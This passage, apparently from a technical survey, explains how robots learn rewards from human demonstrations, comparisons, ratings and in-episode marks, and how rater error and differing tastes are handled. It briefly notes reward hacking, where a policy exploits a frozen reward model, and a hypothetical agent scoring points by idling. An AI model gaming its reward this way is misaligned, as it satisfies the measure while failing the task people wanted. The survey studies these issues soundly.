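Palan and colleagues then had 15 people, six with experience in robotics, teach a physical arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person used two methods. In one, they gave five demonstrations with a keyboard, and inverse reinforcement learning inferred a reward from them. In the other, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparisons. The researchers trained a policy in simulation on each learned reward, and participants watched the arm carry out the policy in a rearranged scene.

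Participants preferred the robot trained with comparisons, both for how well it did the task and as a system to use again (p = 0.02 for each). The robot trained only on demonstrations often didn't try to reach the goal. In several cases, its reward gave too much weight to avoiding the obstacle, as in the example with the vase, and in one test scene the obstacle stood closer to the robot.

Many participants struggled with the keyboard controls, so the result shows that one demonstration and some comparisons work better than five demonstrations from people who can't operate the arm well. It doesn't show that trained operators should stop giving demonstrations. The study also had no group that gave only comparisons, so it can't show how much the single demonstration helped.

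Participants didn't find the system with comparisons easier to use, and one had trouble telling what the clips were meant to show. Bıyık and colleagues attribute some of this difficulty to how the program chose its questions. It picked pairs where it couldn't predict which clip the person would prefer, and these could include two identical clips. The researchers replaced this rule with information gain, which is high when the robot can't predict the answer but the person would find it obvious. In tests with 15 people in simulation and 12 on the arm, participants rated the new questions as significantly easier. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from their answers.

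A person's choice of how to give feedback can also be informative. Reward-rational choice treats every kind of feedback as a choice among options, so a robot can combine corrections, comparisons and demonstrations in one calculation. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) adds that when someone switches a robot off but could have corrected its path, their decision not to correct it is also informative. In a simulated example, a robot that took this into account ruled out more reward functions than one that didn't.

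### Learning from ranked failures

A robot trained by inverse reinforcement learning is unlikely to improve much on a poor demonstrator, because the method treats the demonstrations as close to the best possible behaviour. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) instead have someone rank the demonstrations from worst to best, then train the reward model to score them in that order.

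T-REX picks two demonstrations at random, cuts a short clip from each, and labels the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration as better. It then trains the reward model with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Some labels are wrong because a good run can include a stumble, but a few demonstrations provide thousands of pairs. If three runs by a hopping robot cover one, two and three metres, and the model learns to reward speed, a ten-metre run would score higher than any demonstration, and reinforcement learning can then search for such a run.

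Brown and colleagues tested their method on three simulated robots, using demonstrations from a software agent. They trained the agent on the true reward, recorded it at regular stages, kept only the worst 9 to 40 recordings and ranked them by true return. They then trained the reward model on 5,000 pairs of 50-step clips. Across these tasks and a set of Atari games, the resulting policies often did more than twice as well as the best demonstration. The method also worked when the ranking contained errors, and when there was no ranker and a learner's later attempts were simply assumed to be better than its earlier ones.

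Going beyond the demonstrations is safe only if the features that separate less bad runs from worse ones remain good when the policy takes them further. Suppose the faster hopping runs also lean further forward. The reward model might learn to reward leaning, which fits every demonstration, and the new policy would make the robot lean until it fell over. Ranking also can't teach a skill that none of the demonstrations contains. If every attempt fails before the robot touches the cup, the ranking contains no information about how to lift it.

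Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model could overfit but argue that the large number of pairs prevents this. However, T-REX finishes training its reward model before the policy starts learning, and Ibarz and colleagues saw reward hacking in that setup. Collecting a few new comparisons while the policy trains would be a sensible safeguard.

### Scores on a short scale

A comparison can't show that both clips are bad. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore ask for a grade, such as "bad", "neutral" or "good", for one clip at a time. The reward model's predicted return is rescaled to a number $\tilde R$ between 0 and 1, and each grade $i$ covers the range from $\bar R_i$ to $\bar R_{i+1}$. The predicted chance of each grade is

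$$Q(i) \propto \exp\!\big(-k\,(\tilde R - \bar R_i)(\tilde R - \bar R_{i+1})\big),$$

where $k$ reflects how consistent the rater is. The product in the exponent is negative only when $\tilde R$ lies inside the grade's range, so that grade gets the highest chance. With boundaries at 0.3 and 0.7 and $k = 10$, a clip with a predicted return of 0.75 has a 58% chance of "good", 41% of "neutral" and under 2% of "bad".

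The boundaries adjust to the rater. If someone calls 30 out of 100 clips bad, the first boundary falls between the 30th and 31st lowest predicted returns, so a strict rater has a wider range for "bad". This helps with the calibration problem described in the first section, but only for one rater at a time, because a strict and a lenient rater who label the same dataset have to share one set of boundaries.

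*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) argues that the loss ignores the order of the grades and so penalizes mistaking a 4 for a 3 as much as mistaking it for a 1. That is true of an ordinary classifier but doesn't seem to apply to this formula. For the clip above, the loss is 0.90 if the rater says "neutral" and 4.05 if the rater says "bad", because all the grades lie on the same scale.

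In White and colleagues' simulations, which used a scripted rater and equal numbers of labels, grades did better than comparisons on both tasks, but only when the scale had the right number of grades. That number was five or six for the two-legged walker and two or three for the four-legged figure, where adding more grades made the results worse. White and colleagues think the boundaries they set between the scripted rater's grades may be responsible. An engineer with a new task wouldn't know in advance how many grades to use.

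Comparisons worked better than exact scores on robot tasks in 2017, but the reward model in White and colleagues' method only has to place a clip in the right range, not match its exact total. In their tests with human raters, they report that grades could work better than comparisons and that people found grading less demanding and less frustrating. The crowd workers in Shah and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, made more errors when scoring than when comparing. Their tasks included estimating distances and counting spelling mistakes, which may be harder than choosing from a few named grades.

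People can also give useful scores for tasks they do badly themselves. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), describes an experiment with Deep TAMER, a method in which a person scores the agent's actions as they happen. The agent played better than the people who trained it.

### Six kinds of feedback from a program

The widest comparison of label types comes from Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They wrote a program that simulates six kinds of feedback:

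| Feedback | What a person would do | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Score a clip from 1 to 10 | Sorts returns into ten ranges of equal width |
| Comparison | Choose the better of two clips | Picks the higher return and skips pairs that are nearly equal |
| Demonstration | Perform the task | Records the best trained agent and ranks it above random behaviour |
| Correction | Improve on a clip | Has the best agent start from the same state and keeps the result if it earns more |
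| Description | Say how good a type of situation is | Groups similar states and actions and gives each group's average reward |
| Descriptive comparison | Say which type of situation is better | Compares the averages of two groups |

The researchers trained reward models on 10,000 labels for each kind of feedback in ten simulated environments, including walking figures, a robot arm and highway driving. Descriptions and descriptive comparisons generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations were best for the swimmer. In three environments, agents trained with some kinds of feedback matched the expert agent. For the swimmer and the four-legged Ant, the agents did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. Across the environments, other kinds of feedback equalled or beat ordinary comparisons.

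The success of descriptions is weak evidence about which kind of feedback to collect from people. Each description gives the true average reward for a small group of similar situations, so 10,000 descriptions specify the reward function in far more detail than 10,000 comparisons can. A person would have to understand thousands of groups of joint angles and torques to give such descriptions, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting them would be difficult.

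Descriptions were also affected least when the researchers added errors, while the match with the true reward weakened more for ratings and comparisons. Moderate errors sometimes improved the agent's performance, especially when the feedback consisted of corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that the errors kept the reward model from relying too much on nearly identical pairs.

Reward models that closely matched the true reward didn't reliably produce good agents. The models for Ant produced poor agents despite a close match, while those for a humanoid figure matched less well but produced agents close to expert level. Measuring the match is useful for checking labels, as in the *Uni-RLHF* experiments, but an engineer still has to train a policy to find out whether the reward works.

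Metz and colleagues then combined all six kinds of feedback by averaging the reward models' predictions, with or without extra weight for the more certain models. On the running cheetah, the combination did as well as the best single kind. On the two-legged walker, it did no better than the six kinds did on average. Their early tests suggested that combining only some of the kinds works better than combining all six. Averaging gives every kind the same role, whereas the gains in DemPref and the Atari experiments came from using demonstrations as a starting point and comparisons to refine it.

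### What an hour of a person's time buys

The same number of labels can take very different amounts of work. Ibarz and colleagues are unusual in measuring performance against human time, which they calculate from a rate of 750 comparisons an hour plus the length of the recorded demonstrations. They conclude that adding demonstrations typically halves the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

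In Q\*bert, the saving was larger. Using comparisons alone took 6,800 labels and about nine hours of human time. An agent trained with 84 minutes of recordings and 1,133 comparisons did better, and took about 2 hours and 55 minutes of human time in total. In Montezuma's Revenge, nine hours of comparisons had produced no progress, but 20 minutes of recordings made progress possible.

These figures don't include the years of practice behind an expert's recordings. Most of them also hold only if people answer as well as the scripted rater, which they didn't in Breakout, Pong or Montezuma's Revenge.

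Palan and colleagues report that teaching the arm took about 30 minutes of human time, but they don't say how long each of the two methods took. They chose five demonstrations for one method and 15 comparisons for the other because these gave similar accuracy in simulation, so the study didn't compare equal amounts of time. The program also needed about 45 seconds to generate each question, or about 11 minutes of waiting for 15 questions. Bıyık and colleagues propose that the robot should stop asking when the burden of a question, such as the time it takes, outweighs the information it is likely to provide. In their experiments, they assigned either the same fixed burden to every question or a lower one to questions that are easier to interpret.

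For T-REX, a rater who never makes mistakes would need at least 29 comparisons to rank a dozen demonstrations. This is little work compared with recording the demonstrations, but in the robot experiments a program recorded and ranked them, so there was no human time to measure.

In the simulated test by White and colleagues, a person would watch 1,000 clips to give 1,000 grades and 2,000 clips to make 1,000 comparisons. The advantage of grades could therefore be larger per hour than per label, unless people take longer to decide on a grade than on a comparison.

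Metz and colleagues used only simulated feedback, with the same number of labels for each type. A person making 750 comparisons an hour would need about 13 hours to make 10,000. Ten thousand demonstrations or corrections would probably take far longer, because the person would have to control a simulated body for each one.

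## How human raters judge robot behaviour

A rater's choice between two clips can have several causes, but most methods for learning from comparisons treat it as possibly noisy evidence about a single reward function. Suppose a rater watches two clips of a robot carrying a cup to a sink and picks the slower one. The rater may have pressed the wrong key, or guessed because the clips looked alike. The camera angle may have made the faster robot look as if it was about to spill, a mistake most people would make. Or the rater may want robots to move slowly around crockery.

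Asking again can help tell these apart. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, separate conflicts between raters from cases in which one rater answers the same question differently on two occasions. Together, the two checks give a rough diagnosis:

| Cause | Same rater, asked again | Other raters, same pair | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slip | Usually corrects it | Mostly give the other answer | More labels, or more weight for careful raters |
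| Pair too close to call | May change the answer | Split about evenly | Accepting ties, choosing clearer pairs |
| Shared mistake | Repeats it | Make the same mistake | Clearer instructions, training, a better view |
| Difference in taste | Repeats it | Divide into groups that persist across many pairs | A separate reward for each group |

Few public preference datasets allow either check. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) points out that such datasets rarely both include several people's labels for the same pair and identify who gave each one.

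Published error rates usually combine all four causes of error. Chhan and colleagues cite rates of 12% to 37% from Brown and colleagues' work on ranked demonstrations, and the contractors in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments were wrong 5% to 10% of the time. When researchers measure errors against a benchmark's score, they count raters as mistaken for preferring behaviour that the score doesn't reward.

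### Return and regret

Even a careful rater may not add up rewards the way the usual Bradley–Terry loss assumes. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives an example in which every step has a reward of −1. Two clips of two steps both have a return of −2, so the usual model predicts that raters will choose between them at random. The paper suggests that its readers will probably prefer one of them.

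The alternative it describes is regret, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. When every action has a fixed effect, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(R(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big),$$

where $R(\sigma)$ is the clip's return and $V^*(s)$ is the highest return the robot could still earn from state $s$. Take a robot that starts five steps from the sink:

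| Clip | Return | Best possible from the start | Best possible from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the sink | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away from it | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

Using negative regret instead of return in the Bradley–Terry formula raises the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first clip from 50% to 98%.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) introduced the regret model of preference and tested it on comparisons that people made in a task where every action had a fixed effect. Regret described their answers better than return did, and using it produced reward functions closer to what people wanted. A physical robot's actions are less predictable, so the result may not fully apply to clips of a robot arm.

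When raters judge by regret, comparisons of equal-length clips can also help identify a constant added to every step's reward, which they cannot do when raters judge by return. If each step earned one point instead of costing one, the robot would have no reason to hurry to the sink, and both clips would have zero regret. A clear preference for the first clip therefore rules out that reward function.

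Fitting a reward by regret takes extra computation because $V^*$ depends on the reward function, so the program has to estimate the best possible behaviour again each time the reward model changes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that return remains appealing because it is simpler and so much research builds on it. Contrastive preference learning avoids the extra computation by learning a policy directly from the comparisons.

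Many projects collect human answers and assume that they reflect return. If the raters judge by regret instead, the network learns how much worse each action is than the best one. When each action has a predictable outcome, this equals the true reward plus $V^*(s') - V^*(s)$. The added term is the potential shaping from the theory of comparisons, so the best policy stays the same in the environment where the raters judged the robot. As with demonstrations, the best policy may change if the robot's actions have different effects, for example on a slippery table.

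### Training raters to fit the model

Instead of changing the model to suit the raters, researchers can change how the raters answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tests three ways of doing this:

- showing raters the quantity that the model assumes they use, such as each clip's return or regret
- training them to judge by that quantity
- changing the wording of the question

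The three approaches aim to change how people turn their goals into answers without changing the goals. All three had an effect, but changing the wording made a significant difference only in some settings.

Training is probably the most useful of the three for a new robot task. Engineers can show raters a clip's return or regret only if they already know the reward function, and then they have little need for raters. But raters could practise on a task with a known reward and then judge the new one. The worked examples given to the *Uni-RLHF* crowd, a simpler kind of training, raised accuracy.

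Training raters to judge by regret doesn't correct a wrong idea of the task. If raters believe that a fast grasp is always better, the training only makes them apply that belief more consistently. The instructions can also pass on the views of whoever wrote them, as they did for the four-legged Ant.

### When people reject the higher-scoring clip

In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) asked five volunteers to compare clips of a simulated robot arm opening a window. The interface displayed each clip's return above the video as a reference for close pairs, and the researchers told volunteers to avoid ties. Even so, the researchers show a kind of pair for which most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower return. Their explanation is that behaviour with a high return can still look clumsy or indirect to a person.

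The paper doesn't report how often such pairs came up, so the example shows that people sometimes overrule a displayed score, but not that they usually do.

Regret might explain some of these choices. The benchmark's reward depends partly on how close the gripper is to the handle and how far the window has moved. A clip that starts with the window nearly open can earn a high return even if the arm does nothing useful. A person who judges what the arm achieved during each clip would prefer a clip in which the arm moves steadily from a worse starting position.

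People may also judge a clip mainly by its important moments, which is the idea behind the weighted rewards in *Preference Transformer*. *Preference Transformer* reports that its model used human comparisons to learn several control tasks on which earlier approaches failed, and that the model gave weight to critical events. Judging clips this way may also be why the project's pen labels so often contradicted the benchmark's reward.

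The evidence is mixed on whether human labels need a reward model that looks at the sequence of steps rather than scoring each step separately. With labels from the *Uni-RLHF* crowd, *PrefMoE* reports an average score on running, walking and hopping of 60.7 for a simple network that scores each step separately and 77.4 for a transformer that looks at the sequence. In the original *Uni-RLHF* experiments, on tasks of the same kind, the simple network did slightly better than a transformer, 73.3 against 69.1. The two studies used different transformers and training settings, so their conflicting results may reflect those differences more than how the crowd judged.

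### Pairs that look alike

Two clips of a robot arm can look the same even when their rewards differ by a few points. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects people by giving them pairs of clips with large, medium and small differences in return. These differences were 300, 100 and 10 for turning a dial and using a hammer, and 30, 10 and 1 for the two-legged walk. As the difference grew, people picked a winner more often, and their choices agreed more often with the benchmark's reward.

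Researchers commonly ask raters to compare pairs of clips on which several reward models disagree, but people may find those pairs the hardest to judge. To measure this, Mu and colleagues used a scripted rater that skips a pair when the clips' returns differ by less than half the average clip's return. If the average return is 30, this rater skips pairs that differ by less than 15, whereas the "equal" rater in *B-Pref* calls a tie only below 3. When a program chose pairs by disagreement alone, Mu's rater could answer only 13% to 32% of them, depending on the task.

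*CLARIFY* tries to avoid unclear pairs by learning which clips people can tell apart:

1. A network represents each clip as a point. Training moves two clips apart if the rater could choose between them, and together if the rater skipped the pair.
2. A second part of the loss uses the answers themselves. It takes two clear comparisons at a time, and pulls the two winners towards each other and the two losers towards each other.
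3. The program finds the distances at which clear answers are more common than skipped ones, and mostly keeps candidate pairs at those distances.
4. From the pairs that remain, it chooses those on which the reward models disagree most.

With this method, the scripted rater could answer 47% to 76% of the questions. Mu and colleagues also had people give 100 answers per run on the two-legged walk, with three runs for each method:

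| | Pairs chosen by disagreement | Pairs chosen by *CLARIFY* |
|---|---|---|
| Questions people could answer | 53% | 63% |
| Answers that agreed with the benchmark | 67% | 87% |
| Final return | 266 | 421 |

Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points and the share of answerable questions by 10, but each method had only three runs, so the smaller gain could be due to chance. People also seem more willing to answer than the scripted rater. On the same task, the scripted rater would answer only 16% of the pairs chosen by disagreement, while people answered about half of theirs. People were wrong a third of the time, so some of their answers were probably guesses.

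Choosing only the clearest pairs doesn't work well. In a test with a scripted rater, *CLARIFY* reached a 78% success rate on a dial-turning task, while a version that always took the pairs most likely to be clear reached 61%, probably because its pairs were too similar to one another. A second problem, according to the theory of comparisons, is that when one option is clearly better, the rater's choice gives little information about how much better it is.

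Letting raters declare a tie is a simpler remedy. If an interface forces a choice between two clips that look the same, half of the answers will favour each clip. Over many answers, this has the same average effect on the reward model as labelling every pair a tie, but each answer pushes the scores in an arbitrary direction, and with only a few hundred labels these errors may not cancel out. Cao and colleagues discouraged ties in their interface so that every question would produce a decision, which may have led raters to guess on some pairs they considered tied.

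### What more votes can fix

Voting reduces random errors. If each rater is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78\%.$$

If five raters each judge 70% of the pairs correctly and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. But if they all misjudge the same pairs, the majority is right only 70% of the time, however many people vote.

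Even when errors are independent, majority voting isn't always a good use of raters' time. A single answer that is right 70% of the time carries about 0.12 bits of information. The majority of three such answers about the same pair carries about 0.25 bits, while three answers about unrelated pairs carry about 0.36 bits in total. A reward model that generalizes across clips can average out random errors over many pairs, so it will often learn more from new pairs than from repeated ones. Repeated answers are more useful for finding out who makes errors and why.

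Another remedy is to rely less on the labels. Cao and colleagues start from a prior reward $r^0$, a rough guess at the task, and use comparisons to learn only a correction $r'$:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'(s,a).$$

The prior can be an engineer's formula, such as the distance from the gripper to a button. It can also be code from a language model or a reward inferred from 50 demonstrations by a trained agent. The correction also takes the prior's value as an input, and the researchers limit its size. They tested this with scripted raters on pressing a button and measured the success rate after a fixed amount of training:

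| Scripted answers | No prior | Engineer's formula | Language model's code | From demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors mostly on close pairs | 72% | 99% | 95% | 87% |
| 10% reversed at random | 16% | 99% | 91% | 47% |
| 15% reversed at random | 2% | 46% | 49% | 29% |

The results in the first row came from a different learning algorithm and less training than those in the other two, so only comparisons within a row are fair. The priors helped a great deal, but even the best one couldn't make up for errors in 15% of the answers. The expert demonstrations gave the least protection, which Cao and colleagues think is because the demonstrations covered only a limited range of what the robot might do.

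They also tested the method with the five volunteers, who gave 400 answers per run. The arm learned the window-opening task faster with a prior that rewarded it for moving its hand towards the handle than with PEBBLE. The prior itself supplied useful information, so this test doesn't show how much of the gain came from handling human errors.

### Giving better raters more weight

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best individual rater. If one rater is right 90% of the time, two others are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 79% of the time. Ignoring the two weaker raters would be better, but it is hard to tell which raters are weaker without knowing the right answers.

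*Crowd-PrefRL* does this by looking at how often raters agree. Record each answer as +1 for the first clip or −1 for the second. If the first clip is better in half of the pairs, the average product of the answers of raters $i$ and $j$, who are right with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$, is

$$(2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1).$$

This is 0.64 for two raters who are right 90% of the time, 0.16 for one of them paired with a rater who is right 60% of the time, and 0.04 for two of the weaker raters. Reliable raters therefore agree with other people more, and someone who guesses agrees with nobody more than chance would predict. The method, called the spectral meta-learner, puts the covariances between all raters' answers into a matrix and takes its leading eigenvector $\hat v$, which has one weight per rater. The combined answer to question $k$ is

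$$\hat y_k = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i \hat v_i\, f_i(k)\Big),$$

where $f_i(k)$ is rater $i$'s answer.

Chhan and colleagues tested this entirely with simulated raters, most of whom were wrong 15% to 40% of the time. For the two-legged walk, they created 100 random crowds of each size (7, 11 and 15 raters). The weighted answers had fewer errors than a majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, and nearly always fewer than the best individual rater. The gain over voting was mostly 0 to 4 percentage points, and larger when the raters differed more in skill.

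They then trained agents on three walking and running tasks with two crowds of 15. For the crowd in which weighting had reduced the errors by about 4 points, agents trained with weighting earned higher returns than those trained on majority votes in all three tasks. Weighting had little effect on the other crowd's errors, and it also had less effect on the returns of the agents trained with that crowd.

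The method requires every rater to answer every question, so a crowd of 15 gives 15 answers for each label. The study doesn't compare this with having the same people label 15 times as many pairs, with one answer per pair. The method also assumes that raters' errors are independent. If most raters share a bias, they agree with one another, and the method gives them more weight.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes an approach that doesn't need several people to judge the same pair. It adds a coefficient $c_i$ for each rater to the Bradley–Terry formula:

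$$\hat P_i(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c_i(\hat R_1 - \hat R_2)}}.$$

In training the reward model, a rater's answers count in favour of the clips they chose if their coefficient is positive, have little effect if it is near zero, and count against those clips if it is negative. For a reward gap of 1, the predicted chance that the rater chooses the first clip is 73% if $c_i$ is 1 and 27% if $c_i$ is −1. Someone who misread the instructions and always picked the worse clip would therefore still provide useful data. However, the answers alone can't show which raters have it backwards, because changing the sign of every coefficient and every reward leaves all the predictions the same. Identifying these raters requires something more, such as an assumption that most raters are right or a few pairs with known answers.

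### Expertise that varies from question to question

A rater can be more reliable on some questions than on others, which a single weight per rater does not capture. For example, a mechanic may be right 90% of the time about whether a robot is straining its gripper but only guess at whether it has folded a shirt neatly. A single weight would then count the mechanic's gripper judgements too little and the shirt judgements too much.

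In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) formalize the idea that an answer's reliability depends both on who gives it and on how much that person knows about the relevant part of the task. They point out that existing algorithms assume all answers come from the same distribution, so they can neither correct for differences in expertise nor take advantage of them. They added raters with varying expertise to an existing benchmark, measured how a leading algorithm performed, and tested ways to choose both the question and the person to ask.

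These raters were simulated, so the work shows how a difference in expertise could affect training but not how much real engineers and crowd workers differ. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* notes that the methods it discusses for situation-dependent expertise rely on expertise functions that the researchers specified, and leave open how to estimate expertise from people's answers. Another approach it describes takes each rater's reliability as known and sends each question to the rater whose answer is likely to be most useful.

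The experiments with people provide little evidence on whether engineers and lay people judge robot behaviour differently. Muslimani and Taylor had only three participants without a background in computer science, and most studies of experts also changed the form of the label. A direct test would give engineers and lay people the same pairs and compare their answers separately for damage, task success and style. Lay people might be as good as engineers at recognising a neatly folded shirt but much worse at spotting a strained motor.

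### One reward or several

When raters have different goals, none of them is wrong, and averaging their answers may produce a robot that suits nobody. Chhan and colleagues simulated this with a one-legged hopper. Of 15 raters, 11 wanted it to move forward quickly and four wanted it to jump high, so a majority vote would have followed the larger group.

The weights from the spectral method separated the two groups when the hopper was partly trained, with most of the dividing line near zero. Once more training let the hopper do both things well, the groups stopped disagreeing about its behaviour and the weights no longer separated them. So differences in taste may be visible only while the robot faces a trade-off. With 150 simulated raters, the program also found the number of groups by itself, and the combined labels for each group had an error rate of 1% or less.

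*PrefMoE* looks for different standards within real crowd labels. It trains four reward models, called experts, though no human experts are involved. A further network, the router, looks at a clip and decides how much weight to give each model's score. An extra term in the loss keeps the router from relying on just one of them. The table gives average results with human labels, using normalized scores for the first two rows:

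| Tasks | Human raters | Simple network | Simple network with error filter | One transformer | Four models in a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, walking and hopping | 100 | 60.7 | 67.3 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 100 | 25.6 | 30.8 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Robot arm, success rate | 10 | 62.7% | 62.5% | 73.4% | 74.6% |

The gain on the robot arm is small, and the single transformer did better at opening a door, by 81% to 75%. The researchers explain this by saying that raters agree more on simple tasks like this, but they don't report how often the raters agreed. For one of the two mazes, they write that the single transformer narrowly won, but the mixture has the higher score in their table.

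In a better test of their explanation, the researchers varied the number of people who supplied the labels and kept the number of pairs the same. With ten people, the mixture had almost no advantage over the single transformer. With 100, the transformer did much worse and the mixture did about as well as before. The mixture also kept more of its score when the researchers added artificial errors by reversing an extra 30% of the clear answers (88%, compared with 74% for the single transformer).

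These results suggest that the mixture handles varied labels better, but not that it represents different people's tastes. The router receives the clip but no information about the rater, so the mixture gives each clip a single score. If one person likes a fast robot and another a slow one, at least one of them will disagree with that score. The improvement may also come from the extra capacity of using four models, since the comparison doesn't include a single model as large as the mixture.

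Kim and colleagues use each user's identity. Their method, PREC, learns a small number of reward models and assigns each user to one. They chose this compromise with devices such as exoskeletons in mind. Medical exoskeletons in the United States must meet requirements that include software validation and clinical evaluation, so validating a separate policy for every user would be a heavy burden.

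In one simulation, users give different weights to three qualities, which for the hopper are energy efficiency, stable posture and a regular gait. A user calls a clip good if its weighted score is above 0.5. Suppose a clip scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 on these qualities. A user with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 gives it 0.66 and calls it good, while a user with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 gives it 0.36 and calls it bad. Both answers are correct because each follows from that user's own weights.

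PREC first trains a shared network to predict how the robot's state will change after each action, which needs no labels. It then repeats two steps:

1. It assigns each user to the reward model that best explains their answers. If a user called one clip good and another bad, and a model predicted those answers with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the combined probability is 0.56. A model that gave each answer a probability of 0.4 scores 0.16, so the user joins the first group.
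2. It retrains each reward model on the labels from its group. Labels from other users also count, but with a small weight, so that a group with few members doesn't overfit.

Kim and colleagues tested this with 30 scripted users who each labelled 50 or 100 clips. Three or five reward models gave better results than either one model for everybody or a separate model for each user, which had too little data to learn from. This held for the average user and for the least satisfied 30%, and mostly still held when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

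The safeguards for small groups matter most for the least satisfied users. On the two-legged walker, these users' average satisfaction was 0.48 with the full method and 0.19 when the researchers removed both safeguards, the shared prediction training and the small weight for other users' labels. On the four-legged Ant, it was low in both cases, at 0.17 with the safeguards and 0.13 without them.

The scripted users all judged by the same three qualities, and their mistakes came from the researchers' noise model. Real users might care about something else, such as how loud an exoskeleton is, and their tastes might change as they get used to it. Torne and colleagues have raters compare episodes on one named quality at a time. This could reduce some of the disagreement between raters before any grouping is needed, because two people who want different things from a robot can still agree on which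 episode was faster.

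## Marking progress within a single episode

Naming a single quality makes two episodes easier to compare, but only if the robot was attempting similar things in both. Suppose a household robot spends one five-minute episode fetching a ball and counting chairs, and another stacking blocks in a different room. A rater who has to say which episode went better is comparing two different jobs. This problem mostly doesn't arise with language models, because a program can give a model the same prompt twice and show a rater both answers.

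In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) had raters compare moments within a single episode, because separate episodes are hard to match. To start a robot twice from the same position, someone would have to put every object back by hand, and a crumpled shirt can't be put back exactly as it was. Long episodes also diverge from identical starts, since the person in the room reacts to what the robot does.

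### Five million marks in a simulated house

The team's agent moved around a simulated house, handled objects and exchanged written messages with a person, who gave it instructions and asked it questions. It had first learned by behavioural cloning from recordings of two people playing the two roles.

Raters watched recordings of these sessions from the agent's viewpoint, moving back and forth through the video with the mouse, and clicked on moments of progress or regression. They were to mark progress when the agent completed an instruction or came closer to doing so, and regression when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on a bedroom shelf, picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf each counted as progress, while picking up something else or knocking objects over counted as regression. Asking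 a relevant question, such as which of two balls the person meant, also counted as progress.

The project collected 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. At five minutes each, the recordings total about 30,000 hours, although raters could skip through them. Some recordings showed two people playing, providing examples of long stretches of good behaviour. In others, a second person took control when the agent failed, so raters saw both the mistake and its correction. Most episodes had only one rater (the average was 1.2), so the marks provide little evidence of how often raters agreed.

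### From two marks to a reward

The team calls its method inter-temporal Bradley–Terry, because it compares moments in time. A network takes in everything the agent has seen and heard up to time $t$ and gives it a utility $U_t$, a score for how well the episode is going. If a rater places a positive mark between times $t_1$ and $t_2$, the method assumes that the rater prefers the later moment. A negative mark reverses the preference. The usual Bradley–Terry loss then applies, with utilities in place of returns. With $t_1$ before $t_2$ and $\sigma(z)$ for the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, the full rule is

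$$L = \begin{cases} -\ln \sigma(U_{t_2}-U_{t_1}) & \text{if all marks in between are positive} \\ -\ln \sigma(U_{t_1}-U_{t_2}) & \text{if all marks in between are negative} \\ C\,(U_{t_2}-U_{t_1})^2 & \text{if there are no marks in between,} \end{cases}$$

where $C$ is a constant. The method ignores pairs with both kinds of mark in between. (The equation in the paper's main text is slightly different; this version follows the training algorithm in its appendix.)

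For example, in a short episode, a person asks the agent to put a cup in the sink. At moment A, the cup is on the table. The agent picks it up, which earns a positive mark, and is still holding it at moments B and C. It then drops the cup, which earns a negative mark, and at moment D the cup is on the floor. The network might give the four moments utilities of 0, 2, 2 and 0.5.

| Pair | Marks in between | What training does | Loss |
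|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Positive | Raises B above A | 0.13 |
| A and C | Positive | Raises C above A | 0.13 |
| A and D | Positive and negative | Nothing | none |
| B and C | None | Keeps them equal | 0 |
| B and D | Negative | Lowers D below B | 0.20 |
| C and D | Negative | Lowers D below C | 0.20 |

Two clicks have produced four comparisons and a pair that should score the same. A real episode has many more moments, so its 14 marks produce many pairs, though these are far from independent evidence.

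The agent's reward for each step is the change in utility:

$$r_t = U_{t+1} - U_t.$$

The rewards from A to D are 2, 0 and −1.5, which add up to 0.5, the last utility minus the first. Because the reward is the change in utility, the agent earns nothing for standing still with the cup in its hand. If the reward were the utility itself, the agent could collect 2 points at every step by doing this.

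The team also trained a network to predict the marks directly, classifying each step as "positive", "negative" or "none". An agent trained on these predictions did better than the imitation agent but significantly worse than one trained with inter-temporal Bradley–Terry. This may be because raters click a little early or late. Such errors make the exact moment of a click hard to predict, but they matter much less when the network compares moments on either side of it.

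### What the marks added to imitation

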